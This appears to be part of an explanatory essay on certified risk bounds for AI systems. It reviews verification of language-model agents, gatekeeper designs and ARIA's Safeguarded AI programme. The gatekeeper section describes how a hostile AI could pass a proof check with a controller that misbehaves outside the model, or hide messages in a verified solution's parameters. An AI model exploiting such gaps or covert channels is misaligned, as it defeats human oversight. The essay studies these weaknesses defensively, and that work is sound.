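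The part about proofs now looks too cautious. AI systems produce computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so substantial help with the verifier is available before superintelligence. This matters for the curse of dimensionality because mathematicians usually prove things without listing cases, and they regularly prove theorems about systems with infinitely many variables. An AI system could look for arguments like the one for the 50 rooms by proposing which variables to keep, how to divide a system into parts and what to assume about each part. It could also propose certificates directly, perhaps through reinforcement learning, as Abate and colleagues suggest in their work on value functions.

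An AI system can find a short proof only if one exists. If the transition probabilities in 10¹³ cells had no pattern, no proof could rule out a dangerous cell without checking every cell. Physical systems have a lot of pattern, which is why the laws of physics are short. Nobody knows how much of that pattern remains in a neural network trained to imitate the world, or whether it is in a form that a proof can use. This suggests training world models to be easier to verify, for example by building them from separate parts with limited connections, even if that makes them somewhat less accurate.

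The critic's argument about modeling has held up better. An AI system can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether a proposed proof is correct, but no program can do the same for a proposed model of how people respond to advice, because testing the model requires comparing its predictions with what people do. AI systems can read the scientific literature, suggest missing variables and design experiments, and they may speed up modeling considerably, but they can't remove the need for slow measurements. Even if the proof is ready quickly, showing that a disturbance is rarer than one in a million still takes six years of readings at one a minute.

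### A cheap proof about the wrong model

The 50-room proof assumes normally distributed noise. If each room also had an open window that let in the 1-in-10,000 gusts from the earlier example, independently of the other rooms, the probability of failure within 100 steps would be about 39%, compared with the certified 0.14%. More computing power or a cleverer proof would not have revealed the error.

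Adding the gusts to the model hardly changes the proof. Each room's chance of becoming unsafe at the next step is now at most 1 in 10,000 plus the earlier 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and summing this over all rooms and steps gives a bound of about 50%. The bound is correct and reasonably close to the true risk. All the additional work is in noticing the windows and measuring how often the gusts come.

Faster verification can still improve models indirectly. When verification is slow, engineers have a reason to leave variables out, as with the grid over seven variables that took 30 hours and certified nothing. If an AI system could prove things about models with thousands of variables, modelers could include the windows, the gas heater and the occupants' habits without first checking whether the verifier could handle them. They would still need data on all of these, and some of that data can only be collected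 during deployment.

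## Attempts to bound the risk of language-model agents

Researchers have tried to quantify the risk of language-model agents by modeling the agents' behavior, by combining guarantees for separate safety layers, and by extrapolating from samples of output. None of this work has yet produced a proven bound on risk for an agent that acts freely in the world.

The work closest to control theory places a language model in an environment already modeled as a Markov decision process. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a taxi in a grid world, whose state is its position, its fuel and whether it has a passenger. A program describes the state in words, the language model picks an action, and the verification program Storm checks the resulting system against a probabilistic specification. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic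 Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) sets similar requirements for plans that a language model writes. In its running example, an agent must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid a moving obstacle on the way with probability at least 0.7.

These are certified probabilities in the full sense. The size of the language model is no obstacle, because the verifier needs only the model's choice in each reachable state. But that choice must depend only on the current state, which excludes an agent that works from a long conversation. Someone also has to supply the transition law.

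For text generation, the probability law is known because, if the state is the text so far, the language model gives the exact probability of each next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) and *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) apply probabilistic verification to generated text, the latter to measure whether a model can reach harmful output. But there are so many possible texts that a check can cover only a small part of them. The result also applies only to the content of the text, not to what a reader does with it.

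### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's behavior

Most agents work in environments whose transition probabilities are unknown, so some researchers estimate them from records. They model the transitions as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), experts first choose a few yes-or-no questions about safety. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The list of answers is the agent's state. The researchers then run the agent and count the transitions between states. In their example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. They add one to the count of every transition the experts consider possible, so that a transition missing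 from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. The verification program PRISM then computes the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

If this probability falls below a threshold while the agent is running, a monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table gives results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on simulated household tasks.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
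|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe runs, but it also prevented more than four fifths of the completions.

A theorem gives the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of safety to within a chosen error. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the household agent would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task because they were testing whether the warnings were useful, not certifying the chain. Even with enough runs, an error of 10 percentage points is far too large to support a claim of one-in-a-million risk. Warnings also change how the agent behaves, so a chain fitted to unmonitored runs may no longer describe the agent once it is monitored.

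The theorem assumes that the agent behaves as a Markov chain over the chosen states. As Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge, it does not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

### What the states leave out

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) provides evidence of how large those errors can be. It describes an agent's state by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that has read sensitive data and made an irreversible network request, such as sending an email, is at the violated level and stays there.

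An agent based on Claude Sonnet was run 357 times on 40 simulated office tasks, and the chain was estimated from 285 of those runs. It gives a 46% chance of a violation within five steps from the mild level, but only 30% from the critical level, which should be more dangerous. This is because mild states occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. The chance from the mild level was 85% in those tasks, while in system administration and debugging it was below 5% from any level.

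The risk level therefore omits a fact that changes the probability from under 5% to 85%. Dhodapkar and Pishori corrected for this by fitting a separate chain to each type of task. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the present one. Predictions of the next level were right 75.3% of the time using only the present level, 81.6% using the last two levels and 83.6% using the last three. The researchers kept the chain that uses only the present level, because using two levels did not improve the alarms. Both versions flagged 36 of 38 test runs with violations and 4 of 34 without.

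That is a sensible choice for an alarm, which only has to separate dangerous runs from safe ones, but a certified probability requires the assumption to be true. The chain also has no state for a finished task and implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation, yet 171 of the 357 runs ended without one. Some recorded violations may also have been harmless, because the labels show that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but not whether the email contained any of that data.

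The finite abstractions used in control store an interval for each transition probability, so they stay sound even when their states are coarse. These learned chains store only an average. In the one-room example with noise of standard deviation 0.1, a room at a deviation of 0.9 is about 10¹⁵ times as likely to become unsafe at the next step as a room at 0. An average over all safe rooms doesn't show this difference, but an interval that covers both probabilities is sound. For an agent at the mild level, the interval for five steps would have to run from below 5% to at least 85%, and nobody could be sure that it covered every kind of task.

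Choosing better states is hard, partly because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a state that predicts success at a task may omit what safety depends on. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applied ProbGuard's method to general agent records for which no expert had chosen statements, and used the agent's current activity as the state. Each state had too few visits for a reliable estimate. On records from SWE-agent, a coding agent, ProbGuard's method scored 0.68 at separating failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which does not compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state, scored 0.80.

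### Three layers that must all succeed

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose dividing the safety claim among three layers. Each layer has a contract stating that if its assumption is true, its guarantee holds with some probability. Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption for the next. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three residents, and a language model turns the request into a plan.

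| Layer | When it checks | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorized person made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms and follows the rules, such as those on rest hours and cameras |
| Operational | Once sensors report on the surroundings | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot acts only in conditions it is certified for, and skips a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
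| Functional | Continuously, as the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee holds | The robot avoids collisions, limits its force, and corrects itself or stops if something goes wrong |

Suppose the guarantees hold with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%, the paper's illustrative figures. The chances of failure add up to 23%, so all three guarantees hold with probability at least 77%, however the failures depend on one another. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 78.7%. The exact value comes from the chain rule,

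P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O),

where U, O and F are the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the conditional probabilities may be higher than 90% and 92%. With 94% and 96%, the result is 85.7%.

The paper also gives an intermediate lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. With 2% for each pair, this gives 83%. But the formula counts a run as safe when all three layers fail, so it is not a valid lower bound. With the paper's figure of 0.4% for such runs, the true probability is 82.6%. Adding only two of the three overlaps gives a valid bound of 81%.

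Each layer guards against a different kind of failure, so the others won't catch an error that one layer misses. If the operational layer drops to 75%, the guaranteed minimum falls from 77% to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% brings it back only to 73%. These figures are also much too low for a strong guarantee. At 85.7% per plan, a robot would complete ten independent plans safely only 21% of the time.

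None of these figures was measured on a robot. The 90%, for instance, assumes a purpose-built checker. Without one, leading language models missed 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% when an adversary reworded the requests. Bensalem and colleagues explain that the probabilities are hard to measure because each step of a run depends on earlier steps, layers that share a language model may fail together, and a new model requires new estimates. They call their bounds a "certification target rather than deployable certificates".

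They argue that three layers are necessary because the evidence for each check becomes available at a different time. Nobody can tell from the request whether a room will be closed, or from the state of the corridor whether the arm will later press too hard. A design with two stages must therefore either certify something before the evidence exists or perform three checks inside two components. This is a good reason to check at three different times, but three separate components are needed only if auditors must be able to certify each check independently.

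The functional layer also carries over least well to software agents. For the robot, it can use equations of motion and limits on force, but no such equations describe how people respond to an email.

### Extrapolating from samples of output

Statistical tests need no world model, but they assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. Under that assumption, if 2,000 independent runs contain no failure, the failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that tests of this size typically find no failure, so they give only an upper limit. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures.

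Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior, even if no sampled answer does. Let Q(n) be the threshold that this probability exceeds for one query in n. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, suggests that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n for many distributions. The researchers fit this law to the ten largest probabilities in a test set and extrapolate it to larger n.

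Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴·⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one query in 100,000 has a p of at least 10⁻²·⁵, or about 0.3%.

In one experiment, the researchers generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast the chance that at least one query would produce a specific harmful answer, they were typically off by a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test queries. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice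 questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but such answers may not predict what an agent does in open-ended work.

These forecasts can help a developer find problems before release, but they are not bounds, since nothing limits how far they can be off. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and do not study what happens when users change their behavior.

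Another approach, importance sampling, is to sample from an altered model in which failures are common, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in the original model and 10⁻² in the altered one, each occurrence counts as 10⁻⁷ of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that importance sampling can break down if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that matters in the original. The estimate will then usually be too low until one such failure appears and receives an enormous weight.

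Even an exact failure rate applies only to a particular population of users. *SCARCE* (2026) makes this explicit by defining its target as the chance of a violation when a stated fraction of users is adversarial. Testing the language model cannot determine that fraction, which strongly affects the overall rate. Suppose ordinary users cause a violation once in a billion queries and adversarial users once in a thousand. If one user in 10,000 is adversarial, the overall rate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the rate for ordinary users. If one in 100 is adversarial, the overall rate is about 10⁻⁵.

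Risk estimates also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to forecast failures in deployment. It reports results separately for harmful answers alone, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both plus gibberish.

### How much a record of failed attempts proves

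Developers also test whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Because complete successes are rare, they divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and count successes. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what these counts prove if the agent never succeeds.

One reanalysis uses a published test of two Gemini 1.0 models that recorded ten failures at each of four milestones. If the agent had the same chance of success at every milestone, and that chance were above 8.8%, forty failures in a row would have a probability below 2.5%. This makes 8.8% an upper limit, with 97.5% confidence, on the chance of success at each milestone. The reanalysis also shows that allowing the chances to differ between milestones changes the results little or not at all.

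If the agent must start over after every failure, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. The probability of this is at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵, from any given starting point. This limits the chance of completion to 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

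The proof also requires that the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceed its chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. A cause that affects several steps can violate this condition. Suppose 1% of campaigns use a prompt that makes every step succeed, and every step fails in the rest. Tests of two milestones from fresh starts would find a 1% chance for each, which suggests a 0.01% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests do not check this condition.

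### Two limits and what they leave open

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask what can be proved from an agent's choices about its knowledge of the world. They assume finitely many states and actions, a fully observed state and a deterministic policy. They first prove that a non-optimal policy that depends only on the present state and the goal cannot be nearly optimal for every goal. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is some goal, possibly a very long one, for which the policy's chance of success is less than (1 − δ) times the best possible.

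They then show how to certify what an agent knows about a single transition. Suppose a software tool works with probability P = 0.734. The tester offers the agent a choice between two goals: exactly r successes in n = 99 uses, or exactly r + 1. Each goal requires a different first action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. An optimal agent prefers the larger number until r reaches 73, and the resulting estimate of P is 73.5/100, or 0.735. If the agent's success on such goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for some δ below one half, the error of the estimate is at most

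1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For n = 99, this is 0.5 percentage points when δ = 0 and about 3 when δ = 10%. An error of at most one in a million would require goals with about 500,000 repetitions, even for an optimal agent.

The certification algorithm needs the true probability of a transition as an input, because it checks whether the agent's choices agree with that probability. It can therefore confirm that an agent understands a known transition, but it cannot determine unknown transition probabilities. Lu and colleagues also prove that any world model reconstructed from the agent's behavior must differ nontrivially from the true one outside the certified transitions. Even an accurate world model does not make an agent safe, because the agent can use it to cause harm.

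*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as the paper defines those terms. This limit is much narrower than the title suggests. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. The proofs cover program verification, planning and a problem about paths in graphs.

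The proof adapts the arguments of Gödel and Turing. In the simplest version, a program calls the system to check whether the program itself always stops. If the system returns "yes", the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops. A safe system can't return "yes", because that answer would be false, so the program stops. A person who assumes that the system is safe can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but the system can never return that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan derive a similar limit for systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

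The theorem does not concern harm to people, and it allows a safe system to decline to answer. A verifier that sometimes returns "Unknown" can still prove that a particular controller or agent fails with probability at most one in a million. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result does not rule out safe and trusted AGI under other, more practical definitions.

### Six conditions for three systems

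The obstacles to a useful certified probability are therefore mostly practical, and they differ greatly between systems. The table covers three typical designs, not particular products: a neural controller for a power grid, a coding agent in a test environment with no outside connection, and a personal assistant with open internet access.

| Condition | Power-grid controller | Coding agent in a sealed environment | Personal assistant on the open internet |
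|---|---|---|---|
| Defined state | Yes: voltages, power flows and switch positions | Yes, but enormous: files, memory, running programs and the agent's text | No: it would include what other people know and intend |
| Known transition law | Mostly: the physics is known, while demand, weather and faults need statistics | Yes for the software, which engineers can run but not easily summarize | No |
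| Expressible harm | Mostly: overloads, unstable frequency and blackouts | Partly: escape and deleted files, but not every flaw in the finished code | Partly: overspending, but not deception or bad advice |
| Bounded horizon | Yes, if a proven backup can take over | Yes, until someone uses the code elsewhere | No: others can act on its messages indefinitely |
| Fixed policy | Yes, if engineers freeze the network | Yes, if each run starts from the same model and memory | Rarely: updates, stored memories and new tools change its behavior |
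| Evidence for the model | Long records, but few extreme events | As many repeated runs as needed, but only in that environment | Mostly from deployment, where people adapt to the assistant |

The coding agent meets more of the conditions than might be expected of a general system, because in the sealed environment it interacts only with a computer that engineers can copy and restart. A bound on the chance that it deletes protected files could be meaningful, even if the state is too large for current methods to verify. The bound would stop applying once a developer copied the agent's code to a public server, because the model doesn't include the people and programs that interact with the code there.

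## Narrowing the claim to well-understood systems

A power-grid controller meets most of the conditions for a meaningful certified probability, while a personal assistant on the open internet meets almost none. Some proponents of guaranteed safe AI would therefore let a general AI system affect the world only through products that people can verify, such as a grid controller, a program or a delivery schedule, rather than try to bound what the system itself might do.

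### Trusting the proof instead of the AI

A *gatekeeper* enforces this limit. People write a world model and a safety specification for one task. An untrusted AI system then proposes a solution, with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution take effect only if the proof passes. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the gatekeeper as itself an AI, built with the help of advanced AI systems, but a small conventional program can check the proof.

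Suppose the task is to choose the number k in the rule u = −kx for the one-room example, where the model limits disturbances to 0.4 degrees. The next deviation is then (1 − k)x + noise, and a room within 1 degree of its target stays there if

|1 − k| + 0.4 ≤ 1.

If the AI system proposes k = 0.7, the sum is 0.7 and the gatekeeper accepts. If it proposes k = 0.2, the sum is 1.2 and the gatekeeper refuses. The decision is the same whether the proposal comes from a simple search program or from a superintelligent system trying to overheat the room.

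The guarantee now concerns a fixed rule that reads a temperature and sets a heater. It has no memory or internet access. The state, transition law and unsafe set are those of the room, no matter how complicated the AI system that proposed the rule is. If the disturbances are random, a supermartingale certificate can replace the inequality.

The proof still covers only what the model allows, and a hostile AI system could exploit what the model leaves out. For example, a controller could apply u = −0.5x while the deviation is below 1 degree and u = x otherwise. It would pass the check, because from any safe state the next deviation is below 0.9. If a gust that the model leaves out then pushed the deviation to 2 degrees, the ordinary rule would bring the room back to safety within three steps, but this controller would roughly double the deviation at every step. Requiring that the controller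 never heat a room that is too warm or cool one that is too cold would exclude it. The gatekeeper could check that requirement without a world model, but someone would have to think of it first.

A verified solution can also carry a hidden message, for example to another AI system that later reads the file. If k has three decimal places, 1,201 values pass the check, so the choice among them can convey about ten bits. A neural controller with 17,000 weights could hold far more, about 17,000 characters of text, if eight binary digits in each weight hardly affect the controller's commands.

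Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. If the task is to find the *smallest* k that passes, the only right answer is 0.4, and the AI system can convey at most one bit by answering or declining. Uniqueness would be much harder to prove for a neural controller, since many slightly different networks meet the same specification. Ammann suggests that designers could instead limit how much information the choice of solution can carry.

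### What the gatekeeper leaves open

A gatekeeper checks solutions against a specification, so whoever writes the specification decides what counts as safe. If a grid's specification limits only the total hours of blackout, a controller that always cuts off the same district can satisfy it. Ammann notes in the 2026 programme thesis that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme therefore also funds research on how the people affected could deliberate about which risks are acceptable.

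AI systems may help to write the models and specifications too, and a proof checker can't catch a misleading suggestion there. Ammann lists how much AI can help people with this work as an open question, since it still depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are. A regulator who receives a valid proof also needs some way to confirm that it describes the installed system.

The gatekeeper also controls only one channel. A company could put a model behind a gatekeeper for designing grid controllers and also sell access to the same model as a chatbot. The certified probability for the grid would still be correct, but it would not apply to the chatbot's users.

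Separately verified products can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a large hall has five copies of the one-room controller, each of which reads the same temperature and removes half of the deviation. Each copy has a valid proof for a room where it is the only controller. Together they remove two and a half times the deviation, so a hall that is 0.4 degrees too warm becomes about 0.6 degrees too cold, then 0.9 degrees too warm, and soon leaves the safe range even without any noise. A proof for the hall has to include all five controllers. The same applies to a power grid where thousands of batteries, each with its own certificate, respond to one price.

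### Where proponents expect the approach to work

Ammann wrote in 2025 that the approach suits fields that rest on solid science and in which small disturbances do not grow chaotically. Her examples are electrical grids, supply chains and managing research processes. She excludes chatbots because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also considers the approach less suitable where outcomes depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behavior predictable.

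This last condition can fail even in a grid. Suppose a million households each draw 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If they act independently, the total is 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. A correlation of 1% between households raises the standard deviation to about 100 megawatts. Weather and television schedules can cause such correlations, and so can an AI system that sends every household the same advice about when to charge a car. A grid model therefore needs either a defensible limit on the correlation or enough reserve power to cope without one.

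Ammann also limits how capable the AI system may be. The approach is meant for systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm, or might manipulate anyone who talks to them, but could not discover new physical principles by computation alone. A system above that limit might find effects that no engineer had put in the model.

Critics have asked what remains of the original aim after this narrowing. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. Another critic doubts that anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, and asks what share of economically valuable work AI systems could do if they were limited to what people can formally verify.

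The gatekeeper approach handles human psychology well. If the AI system's only output is a number k or a verified schedule, nobody talks to it, so the proof needs no model of how people respond to persuasion. But this restriction rules out all work whose value lies in conversation, including teaching, medical advice and most of what people now use chatbots for.

On the share of work, Ammann replies that the necessary science exists in more fields than people might expect. The programme looks for applications that could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At £300 million each, about 100 of them would equal 1% of the British economy, which produces roughly £3 trillion a year. Reaching 1% would be a major achievement for a research programme, but it is a small part of what general AI systems are expected to do.

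### Do many narrow guarantees add up?

Ammann argues that the method can be general even if each application is narrow, because the same workflow can produce a grid controller one month and a supply-chain planner the next. This is plausible for the tools, since a proof checker, a modeling language and a library of standard components are reusable, and AI systems can now do much of the proving.

Knowledge of each field is harder to reuse. One team in the programme, SAILS, studies supply chains for medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and looked for the most promising applications, which it is now developing with industrial partners. Little of what it learned about shipping medicines would help someone model a water network.

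Guarantees that cover most fields can also leave much of the total risk in place. If AI systems work in 100 fields that carry equal risk, perfect guarantees in 90 of them leave a tenth of the total, which is far more than one in a million. If an attacker, human or AI, can choose which field to attack, the 90 guarantees may hardly matter, because the attacker will choose one of the other ten.

Narrow guarantees do more when they protect the target of an attack than when they constrain the AI. A gatekeeper works only for the AI systems that people place behind it, but a water plant whose software has no exploitable flaws is harder for any AI system to attack, including stolen systems and those whose owners reject gatekeepers. Ammann made this argument in 2025, and ARIA's programme has since moved in the same direction.

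### What happened at ARIA

Dalrymple published the programme's original thesis in early 2024. As Ammann later summarized it, the programme aimed to demonstrate that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA planned to have a scalable proof of concept in one field by the end of the programme, with grid balancing and supply chains as candidates.

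The £59 million budget covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA intended to give £18 million for machine learning to a single non-profit, which would develop the AI capabilities the workflow needed. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. For applications, nine research teams began work on quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

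ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive without a dedicated team. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants. ARIA redirected the money to the mathematical tools.

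In 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available. This is the problem of the second channel on a larger scale, because a gatekeeper offers less protection once anyone can reach a comparable system without one. ARIA let the first-phase projects finish, and Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director.

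Ammann's further reason, given in a May 2026 thesis, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had already pointed out that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

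These reasons concern the speed of AI progress, its availability and the prospects for agreement. None is that a certificate failed on a real grid or that a world model proved impossible to build. ARIA said its conviction in the vision was unchanged, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. But the decision removed the phase that would have tested the approach most directly on physical systems, so the programme has not provided evidence that the approach works on them.

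Ammann now suggests that verification of scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so verifying consistency would be a much weaker result than a bound on the probability of harm.

The control-theory work continues. Active projects in ARIA's *Funded projects* include one led by Abate on the formal certification of AI agents and one led by Mirco Giacobbe on supermartingale certificates for more complex specifications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

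### Cybersecurity as the first test

Software suits the narrow strategy well because engineers know exactly what each instruction should do. An earlier American military program, HACMS, showed that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carried people. The obstacle was the human work verification required, which grew quickly with the size of the software.

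AI systems have reduced that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It has not yet announced results. A further call for proposals, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and its latest round closed on October 31, 2026. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

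Unlike the certificates for controllers, these proofs usually contain no probabilities. A proof might establish that no incoming message can make a firewall run an attacker's code if the hardware behaves as the model assumes. The remaining chance of failure comes mainly from errors in the assumptions and the specification.

The new projects may supply some evidence about that chance. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of experts, the red team, attacks each verified system. If an attack defeats a property that a team has correctly proved, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false. If an attack succeeds without violating any proved property, the specification has a gap. Eight systems are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a fair sample and the red team broke none of them, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would break fewer than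 31% of similar systems.
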